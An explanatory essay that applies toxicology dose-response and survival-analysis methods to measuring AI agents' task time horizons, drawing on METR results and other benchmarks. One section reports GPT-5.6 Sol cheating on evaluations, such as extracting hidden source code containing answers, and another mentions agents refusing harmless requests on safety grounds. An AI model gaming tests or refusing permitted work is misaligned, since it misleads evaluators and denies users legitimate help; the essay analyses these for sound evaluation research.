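For an 80% chance of success, the expression in brackets is one quarter. Suppose two models both have a 50% time horizon of 120 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, but β is 0.8 for one and 1.2 for the other. Their horizons then differ at every probability except 50%.

| Chance of success | Time horizon if β = 0.8 | Time horizon if β = 1.2 |
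|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 80% | 21 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 31 hours | 12 hours |

The model with the shallower curve is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to complete very long ones. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies that β is between about 0.8 and 1.

Rankings can therefore depend on the chosen probability. If the steeper model had a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, it would rank below the other model at 50% but above it at 80%, where its horizon would be 32 minutes against 21. Toxicologists have the same difficulty describing one poison as three times as potent as another, because that ratio is the same at every death rate only if the two curves are parallel.

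### Background failures, uncertain doses and small effects

Some insects die during an experiment without any poison. Bliss corrected for this by counting only the insects that would have survived without treatment. If 10% of untreated insects die, then 90 of every 100 treated ones would have lived. If 45 of them are still alive after the treatment, the poison has killed 45 of 90, or 50%. In general, with a death rate of c among untreated insects, the corrected rate is

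(observed rate − c) / (1 − c).

Finney's book lists this correction as Abbott's formula. AI agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the length of a task, such as misreading an instruction. The standard logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures can distort the fit. For the model above, with h = 120 minutes and β = 1.2, the curve predicts a 0.3% failure rate on one-minute tasks. If the model actually fails 5% of them, a curve through that point and the 50% horizon has a β of only 0.61, and the 80% horizon drops from 38 minutes to 13.

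METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried a similar correction in one of several alternative fits. It multiplied the predicted probability of success by 0.995, which allows for failure in one attempt in 200 on even the shortest tasks. METR took the idea from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks, but did not consider the exact number carefully. Evaluators could instead estimate the background failure rate from very easy tasks, as toxicologists estimate the background death rate from untreated insects.

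Results for weak models may need the opposite correction. A model that guesses at random passes the shell-script question a quarter of the time, so its failure rate on questions like that can't rise above 75%, however weak it is.

Toxicologists can usually measure a dose accurately, but the time a task takes humans is much less certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors mix easier and harder tasks at each rated length, which flattens the curve. If true lengths vary around the ratings as much as METR's figure for expert estimates implies, the model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1.2 would appear to have an 80% horizon of roughly 29 minutes instead of 38, but its 50% horizon would not change.

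Errors in the task-length ratings can bias the 50% horizon too. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest ratings, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. It therefore expects this error to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. The ratings could also underestimate task length, because they use only the times of people who succeeded.

Small effects are hard to estimate because curves that fit the middle of the data equally well can disagree far from it. If a logistic curve and a normal curve both give a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, the 99% horizon is 2.6 minutes on the logistic curve and 4.9 minutes on the normal one. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks.

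For dangerous capabilities, the low-success end of the curve may matter more, because an attacker who can make 100 attempts may be satisfied with a 1% chance of success in each. The 1% horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 1% of the time, is 92 hours of human work on the logistic curve and 49 on the normal curve. METR's longest tasks take no more than 30 hours, so the results can't be used to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

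Bliss sometimes found that a line fitted most doses but predicted too few deaths at the lowest ones, where fewer than 20% to 35% of the insects died. He then fitted the line only to the higher doses. He thought that a low concentration might act on the insects differently. An AI model's failures on easy tasks could likewise have different causes from its failures on hard ones, in which case no single curve would describe both.

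### How human time differs from a dose

A toxicologist can randomly divide similar insects into groups and give each group a different dose of the same poison. If more insects die in the group with the higher dose, the dose is the likely reason. Evaluators can't change how long a task takes humans while keeping everything else about it the same. Compared with a two-hour task, an eight-hour task may have a different subject, less feedback, or instructions that are harder to follow, and any of these could be why an agent fails.

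Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for 16 features that make work "messier", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks that took humans the same time, models did worse on the messier ones. A time horizon therefore describes a model's results on a particular collection of tasks, and another collection with the same human times could give a different result.

Doses also add up in a way that human time does not. Two grams of a poison are twice the dose of one gram, but METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide the work.

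A model's time horizon depends on which people METR times. In a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If the same ratio in that range applied to every task, a time horizon of 120 minutes in contractor time would be between 7 and 24 minutes in maintainer time. The ranking of models would stay the same, since every horizon would shrink by the same factor. But a company that promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of one hour would have to decide whether it meant contractor time or maintainer time.

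The time humans take to complete a task is better understood as a proxy for its difficulty. The dose-response calculations still work with a proxy, but the resulting curve doesn't show that making a task longer causes agents to fail.

### No observed effect and the benchmark dose

Toxicologists often want to find a dose low enough to be safe. A traditional choice is the *no observed adverse effect level*, or NOAEL, which is usually the highest dose in the study at which harm is not significantly more common than in the untreated group. However, a small study can fail to detect serious harm.

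Suppose a dose harms 30% of animals, and untreated animals are never harmed. In a study with 10 treated and 10 untreated animals, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level (one-sided) only if at least four treated animals are harmed, so 65% of such studies would find "no effect". With 50 animals in each group, fewer than one study in 5,000 would miss the effect. A company that tests fewer animals is therefore likely to obtain a higher "safe" dose.

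Bliss noticed a related effect at the other end of the curve. The smallest dose that kills every insect tends to be lower in an experiment with 30 insects per dose than in one with 300, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unusually tolerant insect.

The European Food Safety Authority (2022) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (2012) prefer the *benchmark dose* in their guidance. To find it, researchers choose a small but measurable increase in risk, commonly 10% for yes-or-no outcomes. They fit a dose-response curve to all the data and find the dose that produces this increase. They use the lower end of the dose's uncertainty interval as the starting point for setting a safe limit.

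This reverses the incentive, because a company gets a higher limit by running a larger study. For example, if the standard error of the log benchmark dose is 0.5, the lower 95% confidence bound is 44% of the best estimate. With five times as many animals, the standard error would be about 0.22 and the bound would be 69%. The method still relies on the shape of the curve, but much less than it would for a 0.1% increase in risk, where hardly any experiment has data.

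In tests of dangerous capabilities, the harmful response is the model's success at a task. The counterpart of a NOAEL is a statement such as "the model did not succeed at any task of this difficulty". Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that the model cannot succeed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all 10, and the result is statistically compatible with success rates of up to 26%. After 100 failed attempts, this upper limit falls to 3%.

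Evaluators using the benchmark-dose approach would choose a success rate that concerned them, fit a curve, and report the cautious end of the confidence interval. For a time horizon, that is the upper end, the longest tasks the model might be able to do. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how more data would affect such a rule. With the original 170 tasks, the model's estimated 50% horizon was 289 minutes, with an upper limit of 1,268. With 228 tasks, the estimate rose slightly to 320 minutes, but the upper limit fell to 729. Under a rule based on the upper limit, the larger set of tasks would have made the model look less dangerous even though the best estimate rose, so a developer would have a reason to want better tests. These figures predate a correction to METR's fitting method that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

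### Fixed tolerance or chance

The number of deaths from a poison depends on both the dose and how long the exposure lasts, but the discussion so far has left out time. One of Finney's examples concerns grain weevils exposed to different concentrations of hydrocyanic acid for different periods.

The *General Unified Threshold model of Survival* (GUTS), which Tjalling Jager and colleagues published in 2011, combines the two. It assumes that a poison causes internal damage D, which rises towards the outside concentration C and falls when the exposure ends:

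dD/dt = k(C − D).

There are two main versions of what happens next. In the *individual tolerance* version, each animal has its own threshold and dies as soon as the damage exceeds it. If F is the distribution of thresholds, and there are no background deaths, the share still alive at time t is

S(t) = 1 − F(highest D up to time t).

In the *stochastic death* version, all animals share one threshold z. Damage above it does not kill an animal at once, but it raises the hazard:

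h(t) = b × max(0, D(t) − z) + background hazard.

Which animals die first is then a matter of chance. The versions give different predictions for a second, identical exposure after the survivors have recovered. If tolerance is fixed, the first exposure has already killed every animal sensitive enough to die, so the second kills none. If death is random, the survivors are no tougher than the animals that died, so the second exposure kills the same share of them as the first killed of the original group.

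An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of internal damage, but the distinction between fixed tolerance and chance still applies. Under fixed tolerance, a model either can or cannot do a given task, and repeating the task gives the same result. Under pure chance, all tasks of the same length have the same probability of failure, and each attempt is independent of the others. The half-life and Weibull accounts of time horizons follow from the idea that an agent risks making a mistake at every moment that would cause it to fail the task.

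Toxicologists can't retest an insect that a dose has killed, but evaluators can give an agent the same task repeatedly. METR did this with GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would give identical results only 3% of the time. Fixed differences between tasks must therefore explain much of the variation, though the mixed third shows that chance also contributes.

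This affects how much evaluators learn from repeated runs. Finney described a similar problem in insect tests. If each batch comes from a single brood, the insects in it resemble each other, so results vary more between batches than they would if deaths were independent. Attempts at the same task are similar in the same way. If GPT-5 passes the mixed third of tasks half the time, six runs of one task give only as much information about the average success rate at that length as 1.4 runs of separate tasks, and even unlimited runs would give no more than 1.5. A time horizon that changes little when evaluators repeat the same tasks may therefore change a lot when they use new ones.

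The distinction also affects how much an attacker gains from trying again. Suppose a model passes 50% of attempts at tasks of a certain length, and an attacker can make five attempts at one of them. The probability of at least one success is 97% under pure chance and 50% under fixed tolerance. With GPT-5's mixture, again assuming a 50% pass rate on the middle third, it is 66%. The pass rate and the time horizon are the same in all three cases, so evaluators need the results of repeated attempts at each task to distinguish them.

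### A token budget as a second dose

Evaluators cannot assign human time to a task, but they can assign token budgets at random, so in this respect a token budget is more like a real dose. The response is now success, and the curve shows the probability that an agent succeeds within each budget. For a single task, this curve is one minus the survival curve.

In the earlier invented example, six of the ten attempts succeeded within 2 million tokens, and the fifth success came after 1.6 million. The ED50 for the budget is therefore 1.6 million tokens, the point by which half of the attempts had succeeded. This figure comes directly from the data, without a fitted curve. *Methods of estimating the LD 50 in quantal response data* distinguishes interpolation from curve-fitting methods, which assume that each animal has an individual tolerance.

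One long run also shows whether an agent would have succeeded under a smaller budget, so evaluators don't need a separate group of attempts for each budget. Pharmacologists once used a similar method to measure lethal doses of the heart drug digitalis directly, infusing it slowly into each anaesthetised cat until the cat died. Finney warned that a slow infusion might not give the same lethal dose as a rapid one. Similarly, if an agent knows its budget and plans differently with 500,000 tokens than with 2 million, evaluators can't infer its result under the smaller budget from the longer run.

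The shape of the curve gives some evidence about why more tokens help. If the hazard of success is constant, the budget for an 80% success rate is 2.3 times the budget for 50%. In the example, eight of ten attempts would then be expected to succeed within about 3.7 million tokens. If the four unsuccessful attempts were permanently stuck, the curve would instead level off at 60%, and no budget would reach 80%. An ordinary logistic curve can't show this plateau because it always approaches 100%.

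Evaluators can also include both doses in one model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln B − β ln t.

Here the chance of success rises with the token budget B and falls with human time t. The 50% time horizon is proportional to B^(b/β). For example, if b is 0.3 times β, using ten times as many tokens doubles the time horizon. METR checks after its runs whether a model had enough tokens, which guards against a limit that is too low for the tasks. However, the model's time horizon could be longer than the published one when an attacker has a larger budget than the evaluators. Estimating that longer horizon requires runs at several budgets.

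## Attempts that end without success

A larger budget can help only if the agent was still working when its budget ran out, and many failed attempts end for other reasons. The agent may give up, or make a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file it needs. Evaluators also exclude some attempts, for instance because a server crashed or the agent cheated.

A single "fail" mark often covers several of these endings. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on real websites, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job. A run failed if the agent entered wrong details, stopped before the final step, or was kept from finishing by an outside obstacle. Some agents also refused harmless requests on safety grounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%, but the pass rates alone don't show how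 much of the gap comes from ability and how much from refusals or from websites that block automated visitors. Evaluators who want to estimate how long success takes have to treat these endings differently.

### Four endings

The only clear case of right-censoring is an attempt that reaches a preset limit while the agent is still working. With such a limit, the time when observation stops is independent of the time when success would have come, a condition that *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data* (2019) states formally.

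An agent that gives up after three hours probably does so because the work is going badly, which makes the censoring informative. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) studied a related choice in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, using a version of the marshmallow test. Their agents could end a run early for a small reward or wait 20 steps for a larger one. Of the agents that stopped in the first six steps, 43% gave impulse or craving as the reason, compared with 16% of those that stopped in the last six. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest that early and late quitters differ.

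Whether evaluators treat an agent's giving up as final depends on what they want to know. If they want to know how the agent performs when left alone, they count the attempt as unsuccessful at every later time. But a malicious user might tell the agent to continue, so evaluators who want to know what would happen in that case have to do the same.

An attempt that has failed irrecoverably cannot succeed with more time. Statisticians call such a failure a *competing event* because it makes the event of interest, here success, impossible. Its time to success is infinite, and the attempt stays in the calculation as a failure however long the time limit is.

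How evaluators should treat an excluded attempt depends on why they excluded it. If a server crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent, they can repeat the attempt or censor it at the time of the crash. But if they excluded it because the agent was stuck or cheated, the exclusion is related to how well the attempt was going.

### Two models and an eight-hour limit

Suppose two models each attempt a task ten times, with a limit of eight hours per attempt. Model A succeeds in four attempts, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours. Model B succeeds in eight, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.9 hours. All other attempts are still running at the limit. The models have identical records for the first five hours, and only B succeeds after that.

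| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 40% | 80% |
| Average time of the successful attempts | 2.75 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Kaplan-Meier median | Not reached | 6 hours |
| RMST up to 8 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Mean time, assuming a constant rate | 14.8 hours | 6.9 hours |

A looks better than B only on the average time of successful attempts. A's four successes took 11 hours in total and B's eight took 39.4. If B's four late successes had been failures, its average would have dropped from about 4.9 hours to 2.75, and B would have looked faster. The average correctly describes how long the successes within eight hours took. But using it to estimate how long the model needs for the task means assuming that the unsuccessful attempts would have taken about as long as the successful ones, which is impossible here because the unsuccessful attempts had already lasted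 eight hours.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* uses every attempt for as long as it was under observation. At each time tᵢ when attempts succeed, it multiplies the survival curve by the share of running attempts that did not succeed:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all tᵢ ≤ t.

Here dᵢ is the number of successes at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number of attempts still running just before tᵢ. *Too much information* (2022) applies the same formula to programs that solve logic problems, because its researchers had stopped some runs early. B's first success multiplies the curve by 9/10 and its second by 8/9, which brings the curve to 0.8. The fifth success, at six hours, brings it to 0.5, so the median is six hours. A's curve stays at 0.6 after its last success, so the data show only that its median is longer than eight hours.

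Here the estimator assumes only that the censoring is independent, but the median gives little information about the slower half of the attempts. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning other programs, reports that trying to minimise median run time led to settings that ran out of time on a large share of the problems, though on fewer than half.

RMST counts each unsuccessful attempt as eight hours. A's four successes took 11 hours in total and its six other attempts count as 48, so its average is 5.9 hours. B's total is 55.4 hours and its average is 5.5. B succeeds twice as often as A, but its extra successes came so late that they reduced the total over ten attempts by only 3.6 hours. RMST also depends on the time limit evaluators choose. With a limit of five and a half hours, both models would have an RMST of 4.4 hours.

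The constant-rate estimate of the mean time to success is the total running time divided by the number of successes, which is 59/4 = 14.8 hours for A and 55.4/8 = 6.9 hours for B. It assumes that an attempt that has not yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed at any moment, including after the time limit. A's estimate rests largely on that assumption, because it is almost twice as long as any attempt ran. The assumption fits B poorly. At a constant rate, 68% of B's attempts would succeed within eight hours, but 80% did, and half of those successes came in the last two hours.

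The same number can be useful even when the rate is not constant. If someone starts a new attempt whenever one reaches the limit, and the attempts are independent, the expected total time to the first success is the RMST divided by the pass rate. For A, this is 5.9/0.4, again 14.8 hours. For B, it is 6.9 hours. An attacker who loses only time by starting over would need about half as long with B.

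### Penalised run times

Competitions between *solvers*, which are programs that search for answers to logic or counting problems, have long had to combine speed with failures. They often use the *penalised average run time*, or PAR-k, which counts every unsolved problem as k times the time limit. It equals the RMST plus an extra charge for failures:

PAR-k = RMST + (k − 1) × limit × share unsolved.

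PAR-1 is therefore the RMST. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), a comparison of solvers for a type of logic formula, used PAR-2 with a limit of 900 seconds, so each unsolved formula counted as 1,800 seconds. In the example above, the PAR-2 scores would be 10.7 hours for A and 7.1 for B, and the PAR-10 scores would be 49.1 and 19.9. A larger penalty makes the comparison more like a comparison of pass rates.

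*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) tested whether the choice of penalty for unsolved problems mattered. Its three methods solved 89, 175 and 213 of 240 problems with a 300-second limit. Their PAR-1 scores were 196, 96 and 54 seconds, and their PAR-10 scores were 1,895, 828 and 358 seconds. The methods ranked in the same order at each penalty, which the paper takes as a sign that the comparison is robust. But no penalty of 1 or more could have changed the order, because the methods that solved more problems also had lower PAR-1 scores.

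The penalty matters when one model is faster and another succeeds more often. Suppose model C succeeds in five of its ten attempts, each after one hour, and is still running at eight hours in the other five. Its PAR-1 score is 4.5 hours, which beats B's, but its PAR-2 score is 8.5 hours, which is worse than B's. The ranking switches at a penalty of about 1.4. Choosing k therefore means deciding how many hours a failure should count as, and *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) criticises the number as arbitrary.

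That paper also notes that the score can improve when the organisers raise the time limit, for any penalty above 1, because fewer runs fail. B's PAR-2 score would be 7.7 hours with a limit of 5.5 hours and 7.1 hours with a limit of 8 hours, even though B is no faster under the longer limit. The RMST correctly increases. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (2022) recommends rescaling penalised scores before comparing tests with different limits. It also describes competitions that avoid a penalty factor by ranking solvers by the number of problems solved and using PAR-1 only to break ties.

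The scoring rule can also affect how developers build their programs. In the *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023), a solver called Drifters ranked lower under PAR-2 than under the official count of solved problems, because it spent 100 seconds preparing for every problem. The organisers thought its developers would have handled this preparation differently if PAR-2 had been the official score.

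### When attempts stop early

So far, every unsuccessful attempt in the example has lasted eight hours. If A had instead ended three of its six unsuccessful attempts after an hour and a half, analysts could count those three as unsuccessful for the full eight hours, censor them at the time they stopped, or discard them.

| Treatment of the three attempts | Success within 8 hours | Median | RMST |
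|---|---|---|---|
| A, unsuccessful up to the limit | 40% | Not reached | 5.9 hours |
| A, censored at 1.5 hours | 55% | 5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| A, discarded | 57% | 5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| B, for comparison | 80% | 6 hours | 5.5 hours |

The choice reverses the ranking of the models on both the median and the RMST. The reason is easiest to see for censoring. After an hour and a half, six of A's attempts are still running, and three of them go on to succeed. The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that the three attempts that had already given up would have succeeded at the same rate, so it in effect adds one and a half successes that never happened. More attempts would not correct this error, because the attempts that gave up would still differ from the rest.

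Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing at random which stopped attempts to resume. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) do something similar in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, where they predict an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need. Because a user may stop an agent before it succeeds, they continue a random selection of runs in a controlled environment. If a run had a one in three chance of being continued, an observed error in its prediction counts three times. This makes the estimate correct on average, provided that every run has some chance of being continued. Lotan and colleagues explain that simpler methods fail because counting every unfinished run as an error makes the bounds too high, while ignoring unobserved errors makes them too low.

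If an agent gives up, evaluators can resume the attempt by telling it to continue. The result then applies to an agent with a user who keeps prompting it, and evaluators should report it separately from the result for an agent working alone.

### Attempts that would never succeed

Some attempts are still running at the limit but would never succeed. The agent may have misunderstood the task at the beginning, for example, and keep working on the wrong problem. A *mixture cure model* allows for this. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse. If a share π of attempts would never succeed, the survival curve is

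S(t) = π + (1 − π) S₀(t),

where S₀ is the survival curve of the other attempts. The curve therefore levels off at π.

A mixture model assumes that some attempts can never succeed and that the rest succeed at a constant rate. In its best fit to A's results, 54% of attempts never succeed and the rest take about four hours on average. An ordinary constant-rate model, in which every attempt would eventually succeed, gives a mean of 14.8 hours. A's results are only 1.4 times as probable under the mixture, which is very weak evidence for it, especially as the mixture has an extra parameter to adjust. Yet the two models' predictions differ substantially with a 16-hour limit, when the ordinary model predicts success in 66% of attempts and the mixture in 45%. For B, whose successes became more frequent with time, the best-fitting mixture is one in which every attempt would eventually succeed.

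Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a lack of success is not very informative on its own. They imagine two agents that have each made several calls to the model without success. One will succeed on its next call, so it should continue. The other could only have succeeded on its first call, so it should start over. Because their records are the same, no rule can be right for both without other information about the attempt.

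Evaluators can learn more by letting attempts run longer, and Jain and Vedam tried this. They chose four bugs in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had failed to fix in five attempts each, with 30 calls per attempt. They then gave the model 20 new attempts with a limit of 60 calls each. One succeeded, at call 17, and none succeeded after call 30. They calculate that the true chance of such a late success could still be as high as 13.9%.

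The evidence may be weaker than even that figure suggests. Seventeen attempts ended because the agent gave three invalid tool responses in a row, and three of these ended by call 30. Excluding those three and the one success leaves 16 attempts that could have succeeded late, which raises the upper limit to 17%. Only two attempts used all 60 calls. The longer limit therefore didn't help this agent with these bugs, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had kept working properly.

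Jain and Vedam also tried to prevent these breakdowns. After three invalid responses, they gave the agent a new conversation but kept its edited files. In the comparison group, 18 of 20 attempts broke down and one succeeded. With the new conversation, none broke down, but all 20 ran until the limit without success, at 57% higher average cost. The intervention turned irrecoverable failures into censored attempts. How an attempt ends can therefore depend on the software around the model, and an attempt that is still running may be no closer to success than one that has broken down.

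Treating a breakdown as ordinary censoring would also hide the calls it leaves unused. Jain and Vedam replayed the recorded attempts and estimated that a single 60-call attempt succeeds 5% of the time. Starting again immediately after a breakdown raised the estimate to 9%. Stopping attempts that were still working after 30 calls and starting new ones gave no further gain.

These later experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. On an earlier set of seven SymPy bugs, Luna's successful attempts took between 4 and 16 calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's took between 11 and 30. Some of DeepSeek's successes came at the 30-call limit, so it might have succeeded more often with a higher limit. A limit that is high enough for one model can end many of another model's attempts before they succeed.

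### Infinite times in a robot benchmark

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) scores slow attempts differently from hopeless ones. In this benchmark, a robot arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and evaluators measure the time to each successful placement. An attempt is a hard failure if an object falls outside the workspace, remains on the table at the end, or triggers a safety stop. Hard failures are given an infinite time, so they stay in the Kaplan-Meier calculation as attempts that never succeed. If the robot is still working when time runs out, the attempt is censored. For the restricted mean survival time (RMST), which has a limit of 240 seconds, each hard failure counts as 240 seconds.

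Arkhangelskiy tested four models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. SmolVLA was clearly the worst, and the ranking of the other three depended on the summary measure used.

| Model | Placed within 30 seconds | RMST | Speed relative to a human operator | Chance of beating the human operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
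| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |

The relative speed is the human operator's RMST divided by the model's, averaged over the four kinds of object. OpenPI and GR00T are too close to separate on any of these measures, so their order could easily change in a repeat. ACT's rank, by contrast, changes because it makes more very fast placements than the other two but is slower overall, so the survival curves cross. Even with unlimited data, the ranking would depend on whether evaluators cared more about the fastest placements or the average.

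The treatment of timeouts may still have a weakness. Each robot makes several placements in one run, and the time limit applies to the whole run, so slow early placements leave less time for the last one. Arkhangelskiy notes that placements in the same run tend to resemble each other, so the last placement in a slow run is probably slow too, and it is cut off sooner. That would make the censoring informative even though the evaluators set the limit in advance.

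### People who failed METR's tasks

METR similarly counted only successful attempts when it estimated how long tasks take people. On the longer sets of tasks, 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues collected succeeded (51%), compared with 236 of 249 attempts on the shortest tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of the method, a task typically has only about four human attempts, so the published time for a long task may come from two people.

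Suppose two people finish a task after two and four hours, and two others work for six hours without success. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successful times, 2.8 hours. If the other two people would have succeeded eventually, the Kaplan-Meier median is four hours, and the estimate of the mean that assumes a constant success rate is nine hours. The median is the fairer comparison with METR's figure, because the median equals the geometric mean when the logarithms of the times are normally distributed.

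In a METR note of January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors agrees that survival analysis would lengthen the measured task times by treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours. METR didn't do this because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

That reason justifies leaving out some failures but not others. Censoring works if someone's internet connection broke after five hours, because the interruption had nothing to do with the task and the task would have taken that person more than five hours. But if someone misread an instruction and submitted the wrong answer after five hours, counting the attempt as "longer than five hours" would make the task look longer because of a careless mistake. Evaluators would need to record why each person stopped to tell these cases apart.

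Leaving out failed attempts probably matters most for long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's curve for human success, which falls to 50% for tasks rated at 98 minutes and to about 22% for tasks rated at 16 hours. METR has warned that the people who attempted the tasks may not have had strong enough incentives to finish, so the curve doesn't show the limits of human ability. But the calculation leaves out more failed attempts as tasks get longer. Including them as censored times would increase the estimated lengths of long tasks the most, which would also lengthen the time horizons of the most capable models.

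### How to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Attempts that evaluators want to exclude caused a much larger discrepancy in June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

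| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes multiplies the model's time horizon by more than 20 and puts it far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

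To see why the results differ so much, suppose that a model attempts one task six times, cheating in three attempts, succeeding honestly in one and failing honestly in two. Its pass rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if evaluators discard the cheating attempts, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six, the pass rate is 0% or 100%, and discarding those attempts leaves no data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks in this way, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

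Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded as often in them as in its honest attempts at the same task. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable. Counting cheating as failure assumes that none of those attempts would have succeeded honestly, which gives the lowest possible honest pass rate, apart from chance variation and undetected cheating. Counting it as success assumes that all of them would have, which gives the highest, with the same exceptions. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a change of wording could alter the measured time horizon without any change in ability.

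METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The usual rule also needs more thought in tests of hacking ability, because an agent that breaks out of its assigned task to steal the answer has failed the task but may have shown the skill the evaluators are worried about.

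## How stable the fitted time horizon is

Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating differently changed its time horizon by a factor of more than 20. Even when everyone agrees which attempts passed, analysts must still choose a curve, a set of tasks and a human time for each task. METR tested these choices in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Many of the checks concern Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured at the time, 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the estimate for such a strong model depends more on the assumed curve and less on the data.

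### Other curves and other tasks

METR refitted the results with eleven other methods. Some kept the logistic curve but changed how it treats failures on easy tasks. Others, such as a running average of success rates on tasks of similar length, assumed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of them shorten recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%. Estimates for weaker models generally change less.

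The choice of tasks can matter more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Having seen the public tasks in training could explain the larger drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the most important ones. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, the small set of eight-hour machine learning tasks, all of which are public. On four of the five, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts on average and Opus 4.6 passed 96%. These few long tasks added almost five hours to the horizon of Opus 4.6. Without them, it would probably still rank above Opus 4.5, whose horizon was no more than 5 hours and 20 minutes, but its lead would be much smaller.

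METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks. To calculate them, METR repeatedly samples task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR found that most of its alternative methods gave results within these intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

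Rankings seem to depend less on the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to models' results on mathematical programming problems. One was METR's, and in the other the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave very similar rankings of the models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### How better results can lower the score

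METR also artificially changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, then fitted the usual curve again. Although this change could only improve the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts tasks of only two lengths, and passes 95% of the one-minute tasks and 60% of the four-hour tasks. The logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can match both pass rates exactly. When each pass rate p is converted to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the curve becomes a straight line in the logarithm of human time. The log-odds are 2.94 at one minute and 0.41 at four hours. If the line continues at the same slope, it reaches zero, which corresponds to a 50% pass rate, at 9.6 hours.

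Now the model improves on the one-minute tasks and passes 99% of them, which raises the log-odds there to 4.60. The line still has to pass through 0.41 at four hours, so it becomes steeper and reaches zero sooner, at 6.8 hours. The 80% horizon lies between the two task lengths, where the new line is higher, so it rises from 29 minutes to 67.

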